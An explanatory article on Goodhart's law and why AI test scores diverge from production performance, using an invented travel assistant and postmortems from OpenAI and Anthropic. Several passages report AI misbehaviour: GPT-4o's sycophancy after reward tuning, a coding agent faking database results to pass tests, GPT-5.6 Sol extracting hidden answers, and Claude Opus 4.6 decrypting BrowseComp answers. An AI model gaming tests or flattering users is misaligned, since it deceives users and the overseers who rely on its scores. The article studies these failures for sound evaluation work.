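# Goodhart's law and AI test sets that differ from production traffic

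## Test sets, live traffic and Goodhart's law

A test set is a fixed collection of inputs, with a way of grading the outputs, that a team uses to score an AI system before release. Live traffic, or production traffic, is the requests that users send to the system after release. Teams work to raise the test score and hope that success on live traffic rises with it. It often does, but the score can also climb for months while users see almost no benefit. One common reason is that users ask for things nobody thought to put in the test set. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an observation first made in monetary economics that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it to measure once they use it as a target.

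The running example is an invented travel-booking company with a support assistant built on a large language model. Its developers steer the assistant mostly through its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every customer's message. Customers have different intents, which are the things they are trying to get done with their requests, such as changing a booking or getting a refund.

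### What a test score stands for

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms in a way that fits most teams' practice. A test case is a single task with defined inputs and success criteria. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the result, and a suite is a collection of cases with a common goal, such as a support suite covering refunds, cancellations and escalations. In Anthropic's sample refund case, a frustrated customer wants money back. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, while an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade another model's output) checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Model outputs vary from run to run, so teams often run each case several times. The test score is the share of attempts that pass.

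When someone edits a line of the prompt or swaps in a newer model, they rerun the test suite and keep the change if the score went up. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes a loop of defining what counts as acceptable, testing, diagnosing failures, fixing them, and repeating. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Practice can be looser. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners working on products such as banking chatbots and call-centre summaries. One described sessions in which three developers ran roughly 100 queries through the system over an hour or two and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another team did a proper human review about once a month.

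The company wants to know whether customers get what they came for. An A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one of two versions of the product, measures this more directly than a test set does. But Anthropic estimates that a result takes days or weeks, and meanwhile some customers get the worse version. The company therefore uses the test-set score as a proxy, which is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble real use.

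Test sets can differ from production traffic in how answers are graded. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a coding agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster and passed its tests, although the database no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code calculated the expected answers instead of looking them up. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever users put in it.

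A test set can also fail because its inputs differ from live traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that test prompts are often shorter, cleaner and better formed than real requests. Whole intents can be missing too. An uncovered intent is one that occurs in live traffic but has no case in the test set, and coverage is the share of live traffic whose intents have at least one case. If an assistant has a perfect score but 50% coverage, the team has no test results for half of its live traffic. Better graders don't help, because uncovered intents have no cases to grade. Evidence of these intents is in the production log, which stores live requests, the system's replies and any tool calls in between.

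### Goodhart's law and its variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), reposted by a central-banking blog, that the breakdowns were most extreme for the measures that had become targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The wording most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the auditing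 of British universities.

Neither sentence explains why the relationship breaks. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can break it. They consider a decision-maker who has a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and accepts anything that scores above a threshold on M. For the travel company, G is success with customers, M is the test score, and the threshold is the score required for release.

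Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, and it affects every inexact metric. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also favors options that got lucky. If the team tries twenty prompts and ships the top scorer, part of that prompt's lead comes from runs that happened to go well, and its live success will be a little lower than the score suggested.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. For example, if early versions of the assistant that quoted company policy more often also solved more problems, the team might start grading for policy quotations. With enough selection for quotations, the assistant would answer a question about opening hours with three paragraphs of terms and conditions.

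Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, an engineer pastes the expected answers to fifteen failing cases into the prompt. The cases then pass, but the assistant handles refunds no better than before. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goals. For example, the company promises an outside contractor a bonus for any score above 90%, and the contractor, who has seen the test cases, tunes the assistant only to those cases.

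*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, because Goodhart was describing relationships that collapsed, whereas the regressional effect only makes estimates somewhat high. A team choosing among scored prompts will still encounter that effect.

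When live requests differ from the tests, the extremal and causal variants cause most of the harm. Manheim and Garrabrant link the extremal variant to "out of sample prediction", which is the company's situation. What it knows about how test scores relate to customer success comes from versions that nobody had yet tuned hard against these test cases. The causal variant applies when fixes make the test cases pass without improving the general competence that tested and untested requests both depend on. Regressional Goodhart would produce a shortfall even if tests and traffic matched perfectly. The adversarial variant does not describe customers with unusual requests, who just want something different from what the tests cover.

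Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in the test set and the mix in live traffic. It would create a gap between the test score and live performance even if the team had never tuned anything. Goodhart's law applies only to the part of the gap that tuning creates.

### How the score and the product come apart

Test sets differ from live traffic partly because the people who write them include the cases they can imagine. They know the product and the complaints so far, and they phrase requests the way colleagues would. Several of Lee and Kahng's interviewees kept their cases as informal lists, and early deployments brought requests that no one had anticipated.

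The team then keeps the changes that improve those cases. In the same interviews, the usual response to a new failure was to add a policy rule to the prompt and check quickly whether it worked. Each step is sensible, but after six months the prompt holds dozens of rules, nearly all of them added because of a case that somebody had thought of or noticed.

Harm to requests outside the test set doesn't count against a change, so an edit that fixes four test cases and spoils the answers to some untested request looks like a pure gain. One-sided test cases are enough to cause trouble. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

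Test sets provide decent evidence of how often improvements break something, because the breakage is visible there. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automatic methods that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed model. It compared the sixteen resulting agents with the originals, running every task eight times. All sixteen solved tasks that the original never had, and failed tasks that the original had solved. On a banking benchmark of 97 tasks, one agent's average success rate rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, which on its own would have hidden the loss of ten previously solvable tasks. Some of these losses will be luck, since a task counted as solved if the agent succeeded just once in eight runs.

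Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found the same churn after automatic prompt edits. On 49 legal questions, one tuned prompt corrected eight wrong answers but got nine wrong that had been right, a net loss of one. These losses occurred on tasks with graders, and they are probably no rarer on requests without them.

Finally, users bring new requests. Interviewees told Lee and Kahng that people "try anything", out of curiosity or to probe the system's limits. Products also change, and customers who find that an assistant handles one problem may ask it about others.

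Adaptive overfitting is a related problem that is easy to confuse with this one. It occurs when gains from repeated tuning against a test set vanish on fresh cases of the same kind. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own scaffolding, describes the risk that the search may exploit patterns peculiar to the tasks or favour versions that scored well by luck. In Mitra and Mahmud's runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and selection and by 5.2 on held-out ones. Holding some cases back is the standard remedy, and it works for overfitting. But if the same people wrote the held-out cases, they will lack the same intents, and a team can pass its held-out test honestly while knowing nothing about how the system handles requests the test doesn't cover.

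### A worked example

Return to the travel company. Over six months of steady tuning its test score rises from 78% to 94%. Live traffic looks like this:

| | Start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 78% | 94% |
| Coverage (share of traffic with covered intents) | 82% | 70% |
| Success on covered live traffic | 78% | 88% |
| Share of traffic with uncovered intents | 18% | 30% |
| Success on uncovered intents | 60% | 45% |
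| Overall live success | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Overall live success is the weighted average cK + (1 − c)U, where c is coverage, K is the success rate on covered traffic and U is the success rate on uncovered intents.

- Start: 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.6396 + 0.1080 = 0.7476, or 74.8%.
- After six months: 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.6160 + 0.1350 = 0.7510, or 75.1%.

The test score has risen 16 points, but live success has risen only about a third of a point. The score reflects K but not c or U, both of which got worse. This hardly mattered at the start, when the score overstated live success by about three points and would have seemed a good proxy. Six months later, it overstates live success by nearly 19 points.

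The work did help customers with covered intents, whose success rate rose by ten points. The test score rose by sixteen, so some of the improvement on the test cases did not carry over even to live requests of the same kinds. Out of every 10,000 requests, failures on covered intents fell from 1,804 to 840, but failures on uncovered intents rose from 720 to 1,650, so the total fell only from 2,524 to 2,490. Uncovered intents, which the test score does not measure, caused under 30% of all failures at the start and now cause about two thirds.

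### Why a rule for known cases can hurt the others

The growth in uncovered requests needs no special explanation, but the fall in success on them from 60% to 45% needs one, because nobody set out to make the assistant worse at anything.

A model receives its whole prompt with every request, so a rule written for one kind of customer can affect its replies to everyone. In ordinary software, a programmer can limit a fix to a branch that runs only under set conditions. Suppose the test set contains several cases in which a customer has cancelled a trip and wants a refund, and the assistant repeatedly leaves out the refund form. A developer adds this rule to the prompt: "When a customer mentions a cancelled booking, state the refund policy and link the form." The assistant now passes the refund cases. Then a customer writes at eleven at night that the hotel has cancelled their booking and they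 have nowhere to sleep. The assistant sends the refund form, whereas before the edit it might have looked for another room.

Rules about scope can do the same. Lee and Kahng imagine a bank's chatbot instructed to answer only finance questions. A customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot declines because the question is about employment.

Commey's experiment comes closest to showing the whole effect on a small scale. Commey ran two small open models on 30 cases of each of several tasks, with and without a set of generic rules added to the prompt. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 went from 4 passes out of 30 to 22 on strict data extraction, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. A team whose test set contained only extraction cases would have seen a large improvement and shipped the rules. Llama 3 rose slightly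 on the document questions, from 19 to 22, so the harm depends on the model and would have been hard to predict. These numbers are rough, with 30 cases per task and one run per case, but a drop from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to the small sample.

Prompts can also accumulate rules. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied prompts that an automatic optimiser rewrites in response to errors, and noted that these prompts tend to grow longer while their rules become narrower. For an object-counting task, a broad rule would be to list every item before counting, and a narrow one would be to treat tomatoes as vegetables. The paper defines a prompt's inefficiency as its length multiplied by one minus the average scope of its rules, where scope is how relevant a rule is across the range of inputs. Length alone also makes it harder for a model to find and use the relevant instruction.

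They then tested optimised prompts on harder or related tasks. On one model, Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from an existing optimiser did worse on all six datasets than a plain, untuned instruction to reason step by step. On a logic task with five objects, accuracy was 43.4% with the optimised prompt and 57.0% with the plain instruction. Results on other models were mixed, and tuning sometimes helped a lot. The prompts had also been tuned on a different model, which may account for some of the loss. So narrow tuning can make a system do worse on unfamiliar inputs than no tuning would, though it doesn't always.

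Even a rule unrelated to any particular intent can do this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a line to its coding assistant's prompt that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, but a broader set of evaluations run after release showed a 3% drop.

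## Releases that passed their tests and disappointed users

Companies rarely explain in public how a bad release got through their checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so for three incidents, the most recent of which involved the word limit in Claude Code's prompt. In one incident and part of another, a team was optimizing the product for a measure, as Goodhart's law describes. The rest of the damage came mostly from ordinary bugs that no test covered, and would have happened without any tuning.

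### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and GPT-4o was the default model. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

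*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the April update. OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

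A thumbs-up is decent evidence of a good answer until developers train a model to get more of them. People also give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, so a model can earn approval by agreeing with everyone. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the new thumbs-based reward was probably too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards optimises the simplest one. This is a nearly textbook example of Goodhart's law. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data alone, since OpenAI offered only an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without that data.

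Before release, OpenAI put its models through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be to its users.
- Spot checks, in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release. They dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them mainly to track progress.
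- Small A/B tests on live users, scored by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The offline scores and A/B results both looked good. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested the best few with some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it each day.

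In the spot checks, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries tell it somewhat differently. In their account, three employees say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave its good quantitative results more weight than the unease of a few experienced people, which it later called the wrong decision.

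The A/B test deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model on that same feedback. A model trained to win approval will tend to get more of it, so the live result was a poor check on whether approval still indicated quality. The A/B test agreed with the offline scores, so the question of when it should overrule them did not arise.

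OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

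### The use that OpenAI had not fully recognised

Near the end of its account, OpenAI admits a problem that has more to do with the test set than with the reward. It says one of its biggest lessons was fully recognising that people were increasingly bringing ChatGPT deeply personal questions. This use had grown in live traffic over the previous year, but OpenAI had not made it a main concern and grasped its importance only after a failed release.

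Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. Lambert asks whether the new model might have been a far better assistant in most interactions and useless only for personal reflection and debate. Nobody has shown this, but it would be consistent with all the figures OpenAI had before the launch.

In OpenAI's later study of ChatGPT use, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, as Gizmodo reports. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, but 1.9% of 2.5 billion is about 48 million messages a day. A test set of 200 cases drawn in proportion to traffic would contain about four of them, so even a well-sampled test set could have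 provided very little evidence of how the model handled these conversations.

Earlier hints came in March 2025, before the update, when Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At that time, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress. After August, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

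### Would better tests have caught it?

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic had built one in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company definitely should have had such tests, and he also asks what they would have shown.

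Some critics go further, arguing that OpenAI tests only for problems it already has in mind and has no check for worrying behaviour in general, so a new sycophancy test won't catch the next failure nobody has listed. The proposed remedies are to test every behaviour in the Model Spec, make a serious effort to imagine what else might go wrong, and give a veto to the staff who try the model by hand.

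OpenAI replied that "Our evals won't catch everything". It says it cannot predict every issue and learns from real use which subtle changes in tone or style matter to people. This is true but a weak defence of the April release, because OpenAI had written down that it did not want sycophancy, had discussed the risk for some time, and had testers who disliked the model. The company seems to accept this, since it promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone and even when A/B results look good.

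Production traffic can reveal faults that nobody would think to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. No falling test score pointed to a cause. Staff and users noticed the pattern, and OpenAI traced it by counting words in production responses for each personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, and the pattern had spread to conversations that did not use the Nerdy setting. Testing every line of OpenAI's Model Spec would probably have missed this.

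Tests for specific behaviors are still worth having. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's later results for GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble production traffic, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the offline test predicted the live result reasonably well. OpenAI also added an evaluation set on emotional reliance in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

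Sycophancy tests can also have gaps. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of several turns, and 94% of the failures it cited came after the first reply. A test that grades only the first reply would miss nearly all of them. *FIGS* also tested a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first. The prompt sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight, from 64.4% of scenarios to 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a team that measured only sycophancy would have missed that the same model's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on 110 other scenarios, which test whether a model withholds support that a user ought to get.

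### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the systems that run Claude, the company's family of models. These bugs, which were unrelated to tuning towards a measure, made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August it sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users had persistent problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Google's cloud service, under 0.0004% of requests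 were misrouted.

The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally made very unlikely tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) look probable. A user who wrote in English might see Thai characters in the middle of a reply, and programmers might get obvious syntax errors. The other made some servers occasionally discard the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault.

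Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial deployments to small groups. It gives three reasons why these did not reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test task. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which made the reports look like random variation. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

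If every one of the 0.8% of misrouted requests had failed, average success would have fallen by less than one percentage point. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran the same model with the same prompt and settings ten times on 150 mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by three points or more. With a test set of that size, nobody could have detected the August routing error by comparing overall scores. Arnob did find that comparing runs problem by problem raised no false alarms.

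A more sensitive test would also have had to run on the faulty servers to detect the problem. The affected users were asking for the same things as everyone else, and Anthropic may well have had good test cases for all of those requests. The tests lacked a condition under which Claude was serving real requests, which is a different gap in coverage from a missing type of request. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

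Engineers also had trouble examining the bad replies because Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when staff can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Some ways of analysing logs preserve privacy, but finding bugs like these usually requires reading the actual exchange. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

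### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads and edits a programmer's files through a long series of tool calls. From early March 2026, users complained that it had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Live | Where it applied | What testing had shown before release |
|---|---|---|---|
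| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | No fault found |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No regressions |

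In the first change, Anthropic made medium effort the default because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Its evaluations had shown a loss of quality, which the company judged acceptable for most tasks in exchange for shorter waits. Users disagreed, and Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff. It had added notices and a selector so that people could raise the setting themselves, but most stayed on medium. A small average loss may also have hidden a larger one on the hard problems that the angriest customers were working on.

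The second change contained a bug that fell into a gap in test coverage, like the gaps in 2025. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Because resuming a long session is expensive, Anthropic wanted to drop old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away. Instead, the software dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change passed human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, but few tests leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

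Of the changes, the word limit most resembles the travel company's refund rule. Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. Longer output costs more, so the company tried several ways to shorten it, including a new line in the system prompt: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Final responses were limited to 100 words unless the task needed more. But Anthropic had noted when it launched Opus 4.7 that the wordiness also made the model smarter on hard problems. A coding assistant can use the text between tool calls to record its findings and plan its next steps, so the 25-word limit probably removed some useful work along with the padding.

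Several weeks of testing missed the harm. During the later investigation, engineers ran ablations, deleting lines from the prompt one at a time and rerunning a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. The 3% drop appeared in just one of those evaluations, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

Such a drop is easy to miss. It appeared in one of several evaluations, so averaging them would have shrunk it, and it is smaller than the difference between Arnob's identical runs. The line also caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have shown a smaller drop. Anthropic wrote the line with one model in mind but used it with three, which is risky because Commey's two models responded differently to the same added rules.

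This change tuned the prompt towards a measure, the length of the output, with a set of evaluations as the safeguard. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic fitted the prompt to those evaluations, but the change harmed work that they did not measure. The word limit explains less of the public anger than its prominence in the news coverage might suggest, because it was live for only four days, at the end of six weeks of complaints.

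Those complaints were hard to interpret. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Many staff were using internal builds rather than the version customers had. Users' evidence also varied in quality. One widely shared benchmark result showed Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, but VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reports that the first run used six tasks and the second used thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score had changed by about two points.

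Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, found signs of trouble in logs of ordinary work that Anthropic's evaluations had not initially reproduced. In early April Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the assistant shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic disputed the main conclusion, and part of the evidence concerned reasoning that Anthropic had merely stopped displaying. Laurenzo also dated the decline to February, before the first of the three changes, so Anthropic's explanation cannot account for all of it. Still, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms match the three causes closely.

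Anthropic's first public answers made matters worse by implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Some customers cancelled. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

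### Warning signs

Most of the following signs appeared in at least two of the three incidents. They also appear around releases that go well, since some users complain after every update. A team that sees one of these signs should read logged conversations before concluding anything.

- Complaints rise while the scores stay flat. This happened every time. OpenAI acted within days, but in both of Anthropic's incidents the company had trouble at first telling the reports from normal variation, and weeks went by.
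- The complaints contradict one another. If some users are furious and others see no change, the fault may affect only one platform, model, version or type of session. Splitting the reports along those lines is more useful than averaging them.
- Experienced people dislike the new version and have no number to support them. OpenAI's testers were in this position, and so were many of Claude Code's heaviest users.
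- Several changes go out together or overlap. OpenAI combined changes that had each looked good separately. Anthropic had three bugs running at once in late August 2025, and the first two of its 2026 changes to Claude Code overlapped for nearly two weeks.
- Staff do not use what customers use. This was true of Claude Code, and Lambert suspects it of the leading laboratories generally, where people work with clever prompts or special versions of the models.
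- The possible harm is smaller than the noise in the test, or sits in a small part of the traffic. A flat score is then no evidence of safety. In the travel company's case, a rule that ruined every reply to stranded guests would cost half a point of overall success if those guests sent one request in every 200.

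## Finding out why test scores and live results differ

The travel company's assistant scores 94% on its test set and succeeds with 75.1% of live requests. Those two numbers don't explain the gap, and the company needs an explanation, because the usual causes call for different repairs. There are four:

- Adaptive overfitting to the particular test cases.
- Distribution shift, including uncovered intents.
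- A grader that rewards the wrong thing, and so passes answers that did not help.
- Test conditions unlike real use, such as a blank customer history or a conversation that ends after one reply.

The right fix depends on why test scores and live results differ. New test cases won't correct a lenient grader, and a stricter grader won't make a one-turn test resemble a twenty-turn conversation.

### A check for each cause

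A useful check changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. The grader should come first, because the other checks rely on it.

To check the grader, people who know the product regrade a random sample of its graded answers without seeing the original grades. The sample has to include passes, because all of a lenient grader's mistakes are there. If the grader passes every good answer and a share f of the bad ones, a true success rate of p on the test cases produces a score of p + f(1 − p). With p at 88% and f at one half, the score is 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.94. A grader that passes half the bad answers could therefore explain the company's 94% score without any overfitting.

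Audits often check only the answers marked wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used an LLM judge to grade answers to 544 questions that most people find easy. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. So the judge rarely failed a good answer, but the audit couldn't show how many bad answers the judge had passed.

Graders written in code have the same weakness. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. To catch such cheating, someone has to read passing runs, then close the loophole and score the runs again.

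To check for overfitting, the team writes new cases for intents that the test set already covers and runs the current version on both sets, with the same grader and setup. A lower score on the new cases suggests overfitting, but the new cases may be harder, so the team also runs the version from before the tuning began. Suppose that version scores 78% on both sets, while the current one scores 94% on the old cases and 88% on the new. Then the new cases are no harder, and the six-point gap comes from tuning. If the old version also scores six points lower on the new cases, there is no sign of overfitting.

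Detecting a drop in score takes more cases than people expect. With 200 new cases, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. With 50, the margin is about nine points, which is too wide to distinguish a six-point drop from no drop.

Scores can also drop on new cases because the test's answers have leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. BrowseComp's answers have spread to academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can come across them while taking the test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answers. A private test set is safer, as long as the assistant can't search the folder containing the expected answers.

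To check for distribution shift, the team labels a random sample of logged requests by intent and recalculates the test score, weighting each intent by its share of live traffic. Suppose half the test cases are refunds, with a 98% pass rate, and half are booking changes, with a 90% pass rate. The test score is 94%. If live traffic is one fifth refunds and four fifths booking changes, the reweighted score would be 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 90 = 91.6%, so the change in mix alone accounts for 2.4 points. Intents missing from the test set have no pass rate to reweight, so the team has to grade the logged replies to those requests directly.

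To check the conditions, the team sends the same requests through the test setup and the live product, and grades both sets of replies the same way. If the results differ, it adds live conditions to the test one at a time: the customer's history, the real tools, a long session, the production servers. Anthropic's 2025 routing error and the Claude Code bug in idle sessions both depended on live conditions like these. After a long-running model caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company concluded that an evaluation should match the length of real runs as well as their mix. It built new tests from the incidents, and improving the model's results on them also made it safer in production.

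### Splitting the 18.9 points

Suppose these checks show that the grader is sound, the test conditions make no difference, and the covered intents occur in about the same proportions in the test set and in live traffic. Suppose also that the old version does equally well on old and new cases. The remaining explanations for the gap of 94 − 75.1 = 18.9 points are overfitting and uncovered intents.

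Success on covered live traffic is 88%, so the gap has two parts, from 94% to 88% and from 88% to 75.1%. The second part comes from uncovered intents, which make up 30% of traffic and have a 45% success rate. It amounts to 0.30 × (88 − 45) = 12.9 points. Uncovered intents were 18% of traffic at the start and have since gained 12 points of share, so the 12.9 points can be split into the loss from the original share and the loss from the increase.

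| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 94 − 88 | 6.0 |
| Uncovered intents at their old share | 0.18 × (88 − 45) | 7.7 |
| Growth in uncovered intents | 0.12 × (88 − 45) | 5.2 |
| Total | 94 − 75.1 | 18.9 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from uncovered intents. Raising success on them to the level of the covered ones would add 12.9 points to live success. Replacing the overused test cases would remove the inflation they cause and lower the test score to 88%, but it would not improve the answers customers get.

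Of the 7.7 points for the old share, which is 18% of traffic, only 0.18 × (78 − 60) = 3.2 were there at the start. The other 4.5 arose because success on covered intents rose by ten points while success on uncovered intents fell by fifteen.

If traffic had changed in the same way but nobody had tuned anything, the test score would still be 78% and live success would be 0.70 × 78 + 0.30 × 60 = 72.6%, a gap of 5.4 points. By this estimate, the other 13.5 points come from tuning and are the part due to Goodhart's law. The estimate assumes that tuning caused the whole fall from 60% to 45% on uncovered intents, but the newly arrived requests could simply be harder. Running the old version on a sample of today's uncovered requests would show which explanation is right. A 60% success rate would mean the tuning caused the fall, while 45% would mean the requests got harder.

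### Overfitting or different inputs?

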